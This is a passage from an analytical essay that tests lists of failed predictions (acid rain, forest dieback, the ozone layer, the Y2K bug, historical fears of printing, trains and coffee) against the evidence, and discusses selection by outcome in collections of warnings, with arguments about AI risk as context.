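The warning about forests caused much more alarm, especially in West Germany, and proved less accurate. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at the University of Göttingen, had found that acid releases aluminium from soil minerals, and argued that the aluminium poisons tree roots. In November 1981 the magazine Der Spiegel put the dying forest on its cover and quoted Ulrich as saying that the first large forests would die within five years and could not be saved.

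Official figures seemed to confirm the warning about acid rain. West German foresters reported damage to 8% of the forest in 1982, 34% in 1983 and 50% in 1984. Donella Meadows, who had worked on *The Limits to Growth*, recalled a similar rise in damage to European trees, from 5% to 20% to 50%, in a newspaper column (Meadows, 1992). She wrote that many people leapt to the conclusion that American forests were in imminent danger too.

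Much of the rise came from how officials counted. The 1982 figure came from local foresters' estimates, and the 1984 survey was the first to use one method across the country. Surveyors judged a tree by how thin its crown looked, which also varies with drought, insects and heavy seeding, and nobody had comparable figures from before the pollution. Half the trees were counted as damaged in 1984, but two-thirds of those were in the mildest class, having lost between a tenth and a quarter of their needles or leaves.

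Later measurements contradict the forecast. Pekka Kauppi and two Finnish colleagues reported in 1992 that the volume of standing wood in Europe's forests had grown by about a quarter since 1971. Nitrogen in the same polluted air probably caused some of that growth by fertilising the trees. German forests held more timber per hectare in 2002 and 2012 than in the 1980s, according to forest inventories. In 2003 the minister responsible, Renate Künast, declared the forest dieback over.

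German crowns did not recover, however. In the surveys of the early 2020s more than a third of trees had clearly thinned crowns, a larger share than in 1984, and several hundred thousand hectares of forest, mostly spruce, died after the dry summers that began in 2018. Drought and bark beetles killed those trees after sulphur pollution had almost gone, so their deaths don't show that Ulrich was right. The early history doesn't support the idea that the alarm saved the forests either. In 1983 the West German government ordered large power stations to remove sulphur from their smoke, but it gave existing plants until 1988. The five years in the forecast ended in 1986, and the trees had survived until then with much of the pollution still in the air.

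Forests did die in one region, the mountains between Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland, where tens of thousands of hectares of spruce were lost in the 1970s and 1980s. Power stations on both sides burned brown coal without filters, and sulphur dioxide reached concentrations high enough to injure the needles directly. The comparison test therefore shows that heavy pollution kills forests, but that the milder pollution over most of West Germany did not do so within the time Ulrich predicted.

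NAPAP reached a similarly mixed result for the United States. According to Science Feedback, it found that acid rain contributed to the decline of red spruce at high elevations. Biologists later showed that acid mist strips calcium from the needles, which then freeze more easily in winter. Red spruce has grown unusually well since the early 2000s, probably helped by both cleaner air and milder winters. Elsewhere NAPAP found little damage to forests, although its managers had conceded in the 1980s that they would not settle the question by 1990. Meadows wrote at the time that the threat was "not that dire, nor that simple, nor totally dismissable". The warnings therefore exaggerated the extent of the damage and how soon it would come, but a checker who records forest death as a false alarm would leave out the real damage to the Czech mountain forests and the red spruce.

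### Crops

According to the Facebook version of the list, scientists in the 1980s expected acid rain to destroy all crops within ten years. Researchers did suspect some harm to crops, which was one of the reasons for setting up NAPAP. But *Acidic Precipitation Effects on Crops*, a 1983 review of the experiments by the plant scientist Patricia Irving, concluded that, on the available evidence, the effects "appear to be minimal" and some were positive. Rain polluted with nitrogen and sulphur also supplies two nutrients that plants need. Irving warned that the design of many experiments limited what anyone could learn from them, because the acidity, amount and intensity of rain all matter and a plant's response need not be proportional to the dose.

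The US Department of Agriculture concluded two years later that acid rain did far less harm to farming than polluting gases did, if it did any. In 1990, NAPAP found no evidence that acid rain damaged crops. The four tests do not apply here because no scientist is known to have made the prediction, so the coding sheet should record it as a rumour about scientists.

In early 1990, an article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the harms people had suspected acid rain of causing ten years before, which included damage to surface waters, crops, forests, buildings, visibility and human health. It concluded that the real damage ranged from negligible for crops to modest for some lakes and streams. This was roughly right for nature, but later official estimates attribute most of the benefit of the 1990 law to people living longer, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles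 that damage the heart and lungs. Health had received much less attention in the campaign than lakes and trees.

### The ozone layer

Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms, absorbs ultraviolet sunlight in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom then goes through a cycle:

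Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland had a hypothesis and some laboratory chemistry, and estimates of ozone loss rose and fell as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. National Academy of Sciences panels put the eventual loss, if CFC production stayed constant, at 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A sceptic writing in 1984 could reasonably have said that the scare was fading.

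In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements showing that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had forecast such a hole. The models covered reactions between gases, but not those on the surface of cloud particles. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, these reactions turn chlorine from harmless compounds into active ones, which attack ozone when the sun returns in spring. In August and September 1987 an aircraft carried the chemist James Anderson's instruments into the hole. They showed that as chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, ozone fell almost in mirror image.

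That settled the mechanism. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the flights were still going on and before the evidence was complete. The first version would not have been enough, since it only required rich countries to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

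For ozone, the comparison is between periods rather than countries, because all countries share one stratosphere. While chlorine was building up, the ozone hole grew quickly, with ozone losses of up to 60%, and ozone over the middle latitudes fell by about 4 to 5% a decade. After the phase-out, the hole stopped growing.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled a world in which ozone-depleting chemicals were not regulated and their production grew by 3% a year. They simulated how the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and temperature would affect one another. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the polar holes lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years because the air there became cold enough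 for the reactions seen over Antarctica. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers.

The 67% loss assumes that CFC production grows 3% a year, which multiplies it about tenfold in 80 years. That requires the world never to react, and it's hard to believe that people would have kept making CFCs while their skin burned ever faster. A late reaction would have reduced the harm, but it might still have been severe, because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years and would have kept doing damage long after the factories closed. The 2020 figure relies on a less extreme assumption. A simpler calculation from 1996, which Science Feedback also cites, put the loss at 10% by 1999 if use had kept growing.

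Scientists made at least one short-term ozone forecast that failed. In January 1992, Meadows writes, they warned that a massive hole was about to open over the Northern Hemisphere, where chlorine had reached record levels. The winter was much warmer than normal, the cloud particles did not form, and the hole never appeared. No treaty could have cut the chlorine within weeks, so this forecast does not count as an averted warning. Although it was wrong about the weather, the danger was real, since the Arctic lost large amounts of ozone in the cold springs of 2011 and 2020.

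The size of the hole in any one year still depends on the weather. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its peak ozone loss was 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the modelling study, estimated that the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres, could have been up to about 3.5 million larger with chemicals at their 2000 level. Neither year on its own is good evidence of whether the treaty has worked.

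The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere is a steadier measure. Since about 2000, their levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports newer research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories use as raw materials could together delay recovery by up to a decade. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

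Lists of failed predictions also misrepresent the ozone case by omitting that the official 1984 estimates were too low. The worst damage came in a place and at a speed that nobody had warned about.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read the year 2000 as 1900 and get interest calculations, expiry dates and schedules wrong. The fault was real and caused some failures before 2000. In the late 1990s the tills at a Michigan greengrocer crashed repeatedly when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. People disagreed about what would happen when thousands of such faults occurred together.

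Officials were worried but unsure how serious the problem would be. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, as FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes him. In its first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the committee complained that national emergency planning was only beginning and that company boards left the matter to technicians. Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999) quotes the committee's verdict that talk of the death of civilisation "has been greatly exaggerated", but that more work was needed to avert "serious disruptions".

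Others forecast much worse. The religious writer Gary North ran a website predicting that power and banking would fail and society would then break down. Edward Yourdon, a respected software engineer, wrote a bestseller on preparing a household for long disruptions and moved to New Mexico. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%. Bruce Webster, who had written a Y2K survival guide, replied to the Senate report with *Darker Than You Think* (1999) the day after its release, arguing that the outlook was worse than the senators had said.

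Midnight on 1 January 2000 passed quietly. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), records hundreds of faults, most of them quickly corrected. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system lost part of its capacity, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. A more serious fault was discovered later in Sheffield, England. From January 2000, a hospital computer there miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their babies' risk of Down's syndrome.

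The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug, and worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Bennett's committee judged that the money "was indeed necessary". On this reading, there was little trouble because engineers had corrected real faults in payroll, banking and billing systems. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations set up with World Bank money, also attributed the outcome to a worldwide effort.

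Both bodies were judging their own work, and the comparison with less prepared countries is awkward for them. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States, and the committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". John Quiggin, an Australian economist, later argued that countries and small firms that did little fared about as well as those that spent heavily, and that waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

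The committee offered four explanations:

- Nobody had known how automated other countries were, or how ready.
- Countries that started late copied the leaders' methods and did a great deal in the last two months of 1999, often by simply turning the clocks back.
- Multinational companies made their foreign branches, and so the host countries' suppliers, prepare.
- Operators who had run out of time switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty.

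These explanations are plausible, but the committee thought of them after the surprise, when reasons are easiest to find. Some have independent support. About 120 countries sent delegates to the UN's first meeting on the bug in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who ran the American government's effort, thought probably half weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries came in June 1999, and nearly all had a serious national programme.

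The spending figures also show a smaller contrast than sceptics suggest. International Data Corporation, a market research firm, put world spending at $320 billion, of which $134 billion was American. The United States thus accounted for 42% of the spending but, by the committee's estimate, only a quarter of the world's computers, so it spent about twice as much per computer as the rest of the world (0.42/0.25 against 0.58/0.75). Since other countries still did some work, their good fortune is only moderate evidence that the work was unnecessary.

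Governments abroad also under-reported faults. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center although reliable news services had described some. Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. An embarrassed government could hide a billing error but not a national blackout or a banking collapse. The number of moderate failures is therefore uncertain, but the experience of the less prepared countries still refutes the forecasts of breakdown.

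The sceptics' clearest evidence is the embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, lifts and power equipment. People feared these most because nobody could easily find or repair them all. Analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 projected that 2 to 3% would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the lower figure came from testing how often the chips would fail. That part of the warning was a false alarm, and anyone still forecasting collapse in December 1999 could have known it.

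No one has convincingly modelled what would have happened in 2000 if the software had not been repaired, so the fourth test is inconclusive. Without the repairs, large organisations would probably have had weeks of wrong bills, late wages and stalled orders, which the senators' phrase "serious disruptions" describes fairly. Preventing this probably took much less than the full $100 billion, though how much is unknown.

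### The claims scored

In the table's comparison column, "partly" means that the harm appeared only in a few places or in a much milder form. Each verdict applies to the claim as worded, since a less drastic version would often score better.

| Claim | Mechanism | Remedy in time | Harm without the remedy | Model of the untreated world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain kills fish in sensitive lakes | Yes | No, but cuts later reversed some damage | Yes | Lakes stay acidic | Confirmed, partly repaired |
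| Large German forests die by 1986 | Partly | No | Partly, in the most polluted mountains | None | Exaggerated |
| Acid rain destroys all crops in ten years | No | Not needed | No | None | Never predicted by scientists |
| CFCs destroy much of the ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the Antarctic hole grew | 17% lost by 2020 | Averted |
| A northern ozone hole opens in early 1992 | Yes | No | No | None | Failed forecast |
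| The year 2000 bug causes serious disruptions | Yes | Yes | Partly | None | Probably averted, at an unknown share of the cost |
| The year 2000 bug brings down society | No | Yes | No | None | False alarm |

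## Fears of trains, coffee and the printing press

Acid rain, ozone loss and the year 2000 bug were physical or technical problems that specialists could measure. Other lists of failed predictions collect fears of new inventions. People who use these lists argue that the public has panicked over every important technology, and that AI is only the latest.

In a Toronto debate on 22 June 2023, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who then worked for Meta, cited past fears of new technology to oppose the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He told the audience that Socrates was against writing, that the Catholic Church was against the printing press, that the Ottoman Empire banned it, and that people once thought nobody could breathe on a train going 50 km/h. His opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was different because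 it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, had published a long essay two weeks earlier attacking what he called "hysterical fear and paranoia" (Fortune, 2023). In the excerpt reposted in bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), he writes that every important new technology has set off a panic that it would "destroy the world, or society, or both". Sarah Guo, another venture capitalist, told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that people had considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world at some point".

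LeCun and Andreessen both rely on the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper clippings. Its stated purpose is to archive "technophobia and moral panics", and its sponsors support it in the name of defending technological progress. Its most popular posts include the "forgotten wars" on beepers and the Walkman. A 1906 clipping is about chauffeur's wrist, typewriter back and telephone ear. Daily Maverick finds the clippings amusing and describes them as mostly the work of outraged journalists. They are good evidence that newspapers complain about new things, but we need separate evidence to show whether people expected those things to destroy the world. The stock examples are the place to look for it.

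### Five stock examples

The objection to writing attributed to Socrates is in the historical record, but the words are Plato's, since Socrates left no writings. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who refuses to praise the invention of writing because he fears that learners will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates then allows that writing can remind people of what they already know. His worry was about education, and Plato evidently didn't think it serious enough to give up writing.

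**The Ottoman ban.** *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story of an Ottoman ban on printing to André Thevet, a French friar. Thevet wrote in 1584 that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden printed books on pain of death in 1483, and that his son Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. No copy of either decree survives, and Thevet was writing 101 years after the supposed ban. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), a blog post later extended with long extracts from Schwartz, reproduces an 1848 magazine article that repeats both dates and the death penalty without giving a source.

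Other evidence on whether the Ottomans banned printing is mixed. In 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the empire well from the 1680s, denied that printing was forbidden. He wrote that the Turks avoided it to protect the livelihood of their copyists, of whom he counted 90,000 in Constantinople. But a French traveller reported in the sixteenth century that Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal printed books there in several languages but were "not permitted" to print in Turkish or Arabic. When Sultan Ahmed III licensed Ibrahim Müteferrika to run a press in 1727, he excluded books on religious law and theology.

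Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice. He may be right about some restrictions, but low demand would also explain why so few people printed. Müteferrika had the sultan's backing and still published fewer than twenty titles. Başaran shows in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023) that religious scholars, rather than simply resisting him, checked his proofs and later ran the imperial press, where calligraphers also worked. Ayalon points out in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's decree lists as many as ten benefits of printing. The recorded objections were about the copyists' income and the dignity of sacred texts.

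LeCun is partly right about the Catholic Church. It feared losing control of doctrine, but it tried to control printers and did not oppose printing. In *On printing books*, a Fifth Lateran Council decree of 4 May 1515, Pope Leo X calls the craft "invented, or rather improved and perfected" and requires Church officials to approve books before anyone prints them. He foresaw "errors in faith as well as in daily life", as History of Information quotes the decree. The humanist bishop Niccolò Perotti made the earliest known proposal for such censorship in 1470 because he was annoyed by mistakes in a printed edition of Pliny, not for religious reasons.

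The fear was well founded by the Church's own standards. Martin Luther published his theses two years after the decree, and printers spread his pamphlets across Germany. The religious wars that followed had many other causes, but they killed millions of people, which was worse than anything Leo had warned of.

The idea that train passengers couldn't breathe may come from a remark attributed to Dionysius Lardner, a London professor, but Hooniverse, a motoring blog, notes that there is no record that he held that opinion. A better-known story concerns a report by Bavaria's royal medical board from about 1835, when Germany's first steam railway opened. The doctors supposedly warned that fast motion would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*, that watching a passing train could also cause it, and that the state should put up fences at least six feet high.

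In *Expertise Lost*, the sociologist Joerges (1994) describes how the report spread. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke cited it to mock southern Germans, later historians copied the citation from one another, and Hitler used the story in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts. A historian questioned it in 1920, and researchers then searched the Bavarian archives repeatedly without finding the report. The closest thing to a source is a complaint by a barber, licensed as a "second class healer", that steam and speed would make people ill. Much of Joerges's article is satire about technology experts, but the archive searches were real. Gizmodo has nevertheless repeated the report as fact. The first German trains reached only 20 to 30 km/h, according to Deutinger (2012), in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*. Such stories are even older than railways. In *Railway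 Adventures and Anecdotes*, a Victorian collection, a coach traveller hears that passengers have died of apoplexy from going eight miles an hour.

Harrington writes in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that many people saw railways as unnatural and opposed them strongly. Doctors argued for decades about "railway spine", a set of lasting symptoms in accident survivors that some doctors blamed on hidden damage to the spinal cord. According to a passage in American Heritage, the speed, sudden stop and helplessness that victims experienced made their nervous injuries worse. The American neurologist Francis Dercum later examined sufferers' brains and spinal cords under a microscope and found no lesions, according to Hektoen International. The doctors who blamed spinal damage were wrong about the cause, but their patients had been in accidents and were ill.

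**Coffee.** Rulers banned coffee or coffee houses several times, usually because people talked politics there. Khair Beg, a governor of Mecca, banned coffee in the early sixteenth century because he thought it encouraged criticism of him, but the sultan overruled him, according to Ghost Mail's *A cup of revolution please, no sugar*. Coffee had been respectable before then, and Sufi monks had drunk it to stay awake for midnight prayers, according to a Pessimists Archive podcast on HumanProgress. A short history by High-Value Nutrition describes two later bans. Sultan Murad IV made drinking coffee a capital offence in 1633 to suppress dissent, and Charles II of England, whose subjects had beheaded his father, banned coffee houses in 1675 but gave up after about ten days. Frederick the Great of Prussia disliked the gossip and wanted to stop money leaving the country to pay for imported beans,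 according to Standart.

### Severity and standing

The table runs roughly from the mildest harm to the worst. It adds electricity, which Guo mentioned, and a warning about machines from 1863.

| Warning | Documented? | Who gave it | Harm foreseen | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing weakens memory | Yes, in Plato | A philosopher | Forgetfulness and false wisdom | Education |
| Printing threatens Ottoman scribes and scripture | The ban, no; the objections, yes | Copyists and believers, according to European visitors | Lost income, loss of sanctity | Trade, religion |
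| Uncontrolled printing spreads error | Yes | A pope and a church council | Heresy and bad morals | Order |
| Coffee houses breed dissent | Yes | Kings and governors | Revolt | Order, sometimes trade |
| Train speed causes madness | The Bavarian report, no | Possibly a barber | Illness | Health |
| Train accidents damage the nerves | Yes | Surgeons | Lasting injury | Health |
| Overhead electric wires kill | Yes | New Yorkers, after deaths | Electrocution | Health |
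| Machines will dominate humanity | Yes | Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer and writer | Human subjection | Survival |

Only the last row would count as a global catastrophe on the coding sheet. The fear of electricity was quite sensible. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a New York street as a crowd watched, and the public demanded that companies bury their cables. Thomas Edison had a commercial motive when he campaigned against his rival's alternating current, though he seems to have believed it was dangerous. Nobody appears to have found a scientist who expected trains or electricity to end the world.

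The pope and the kings, the most powerful people in the table, had no special knowledge of how the technology worked and were defending their own authority. Of the groups listed, only the surgeons were experts in the harm they described, and they were treating injured people.

The severe warning in the last row is about thinking machines. Jacobs's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* quotes "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in which Butler warned that people were becoming "more subservient" to machines day by day. According to Fortune (2024), the journalist Gilbert Burck found fears of mass unemployment and even the end of civilisation among people working on computers in 1964. A year later the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed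 to make, provided the machine was docile enough to stay under control.

LeCun was right that Bengio's argument is old. But Good was writing about a machine that did not exist, and he described the condition under which it would be dangerous, not when that would happen. The fact that 1970s computers didn't take over is therefore little evidence that he was wrong. These early warnings were also about AI, so someone listing failed predictions can't count them as fears about separate technologies that turned out to be safe.

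### Alexander's search for a valid form

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes the kind of argument LeCun makes when he compares AI with coffee. Taken literally, Alexander writes, it is no better than saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. He then considers several more charitable readings.

Alexander doubts that people who cite these fears mean that most technologies turn out well, because people make the same argument with global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. They might instead mean that the world has never ended, so predictions of doom have a terrible record. But the usual examples were warnings that many people would die, not that everyone would, and mass deaths have happened, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Neither interpretation explains why coffee is included.

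Alexander next considers whether a single example might teach humility, testing an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander once found this a useful caution against calling superhuman AI impossible, but now asks why it is any better than the coffee example. He decides that one example can refute only a person who claims complete certainty, and few people do. It doesn't make another such event more likely, just as one person's lottery win doesn't improve anyone else's chances.

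Another possibility is that the example reminds listeners of many panics that came to nothing. Alexander answers that they could equally recall dangers that people ignored, so the speaker would have to show that such panics are more common. He suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible, but admits that demanding such proof every time would rule out most ordinary argument. The last reading is that each example adds a little evidence. Alexander rejects it with his comparison to Russia's tanks, and adds that even a fair random example would matter little compared with what we know about the technology itself. He ends by saying he still doesn't know what people who use the argument are thinking.

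He passes over a modest reading that does work. Suppose somebody argues that AI must be dangerous because so many people are frightened of it. A sceptic can answer that people are frightened of everything new. In terms of probability, the alarm should change the odds of danger by the factor

P(alarm | dangerous) / P(alarm | harmless).

If alarm greets every technology, its probability is 1 whether the technology is dangerous or safe, so the alarm isn't evidence either way. That doesn't make AI any safer, and sceptics still have to answer the reasons behind the alarm. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. The argument also applies only to common kinds of alarm, and clippings about the Walkman don't show how often a technology's own developers warn that it could kill everyone.

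### "The Doomers Were Right"

Alexander adds in a footnote that the kings had a point about coffee, because people organised in coffee houses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. In the October 2025 blog post *The doomers were right*, algon33 argues that critics of new things often foresaw the consequences correctly. Books weakened the art of memorising, machines put textile workers out of work, and divorce became common after the law made it easier. Later generations accepted the results, partly because the benefits were large and partly because their values had changed. People who grew up without epic recitation don't miss it, but their ancestors might think they had lost a great deal.

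Some of these examples are stronger than others. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s, so they were right to fear for their trade. The post doesn't give the evidence needed to support the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The blogger also concedes that the critics got many details wrong and overestimated the destruction.

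Commenters objected that the post picks its cases just as the sceptics do. One replied with failed predictions of the Rapture, which some Christians had expected the month before, of a collapse in the year 2000, and of Satanism caused by the game Dungeons & Dragons. Another thought AI risk belonged with predictions of an apocalypse rather than predictions of moral decline, which are often right about the facts. That objection is a good one, because later generations came to accept printed books and divorce, but human extinction would leave no later generations.

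The first commenter wanted the blogger to collect unbiased data. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, marcel2, had asked several people working on AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, but none of them knew of one.

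## Sampling warnings without choosing them by outcome

The dataset marcel2 asked about would have to include warnings that came true, because a list of failures alone can't give a failure rate. Suppose experts in one country issued 25 warnings of disaster over fifty years, experts in another issued 2,000, and 20 warnings in each country came to nothing. Someone who collected only the failures would have 20 from each country, even though the failure rates were 80% and 1%.

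| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 25 | 2,000 |
| Came true | 5 | 1,980 |
| Came to nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 80% | 1% |
| Entries on the list | 20 | 20 |

People in the first country should give the next warning about one chance in five of being right, and people in the second should treat it as almost certainly right, even though the two lists look the same. Quoting the warnings accurately doesn't help, and neither does making the list longer, because fifty entries establish at least fifty mistakes but not how many warnings were correct. The fault is *selection by outcome*, choosing cases because of how they turned out. It also spoils collections of vindicated warnings.

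### Collections that start from the outcome

In 2017 Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy published a book about people whose warnings proved correct. They called these people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess who foresaw the fall of her city but could persuade nobody. The book has seven case studies, according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), including the New Orleans levees, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the fraud run by the financier Bernard Madoff. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says he had noticed how often an investigation after a disaster finds an expert who saw it coming. From the cases, he and Eddy devised a "Cassandra Coefficient", a set of questions about the warner, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics, which they hope will separate sound warnings from scaremongering.

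Clarke and Eddy worked backwards from disasters, so they had no count of people with the same traits whose predicted disasters never happened. Ralph Gonzalez made this point in a comment on Clarke's article, saying that he could forecast a slump for every major city in the world and be right about a few. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks stocks for a living, raises the same problem with the book's chapter on the bank Citigroup. Thousands of competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company, and he ignores most of them because their good warnings look so much like their bad ones. The coefficient also did poorly on the Madoff case, which Clarke and Eddy had studied. When he applied it, he found he would have given those warnings fairly low priority.

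The climate scientist James Hansen appears in both kinds of collection. Clarke presents Hansen's 1988 testimony to Congress as a warning that came true, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute lists him among failed forecasters. Each compiler picked the statements by Hansen that suited its collection.

The European Environment Agency made a similar choice in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos and overfishing. In every case, somebody raised the alarm and governments did too little. The editors did look for cases in which precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to send some, but found none strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists the year 2000 bug as one of two candidates for later study. The volume is good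 evidence that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but it can't show how often that happens.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner examined the opposite error in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume. The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a serious suspected harm before the proof is complete, and its critics say this leads them to regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had collected 88 cases that somebody had described as unnecessary regulation. They found the cases by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "false alarms", and by interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

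A case passed only if authorities had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the suspected risk was absent. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then journals. They classified the 88 cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
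| Authorities never regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Banning nitrites in cured meat |
| The regulation was unnecessary | 4 | Saccharin |

Fewer than 5% of the alleged false alarms met the definition. The table cites Steven Milloy, who later helped compile the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list, for 15 cases, none of which met it. It cites *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a 1998 book from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, for 28 cases, two of which met it.

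Critics have good reasons to think that four is too few. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and his colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values. Counting only warnings that regulators acted on also leaves out real false alarms, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. But the eleven unregulated cases also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so adding all eleven to the four would overcount false alarms.

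A second problem, as with Clarke and Eddy, is how the cases were chosen. All 88 were included because a critic had already called them false alarms, so the study can't show what share of all warnings are false. It does estimate how often the label "false alarm" holds up under a strict check, which is useful to anyone with a list of failed predictions. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that unnecessary precautions are rare compared with ignored warnings, but neither their 88 cases nor the agency's 14 can support that comparison.

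One of the four surviving cases would give a doubter a stronger example than global cooling does. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford gathered the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The government suspended the programme after about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine, because vaccinated people were developing a rare nerve disease more often than others. The epidemic never came. A British study had already suggested that the virus was mild, but it had only six volunteers.

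The experts' vote is evidence that a field can agree to act on a false alarm. It is harder to say whether they expected an epidemic. Many of them thought it "better to be safe than sorry", and Ford spoke of gambling on the side of caution, which suggests they were guarding against an epidemic they may not have thought likely.

### Collections that start from the warning

A fairer method is to fix the list of warnings first and look up the outcomes afterwards. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a study of public controversies over technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur later took from it 31 health warnings dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged them a generation after Lawless, when scientists knew much more. According to the summary of his book in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

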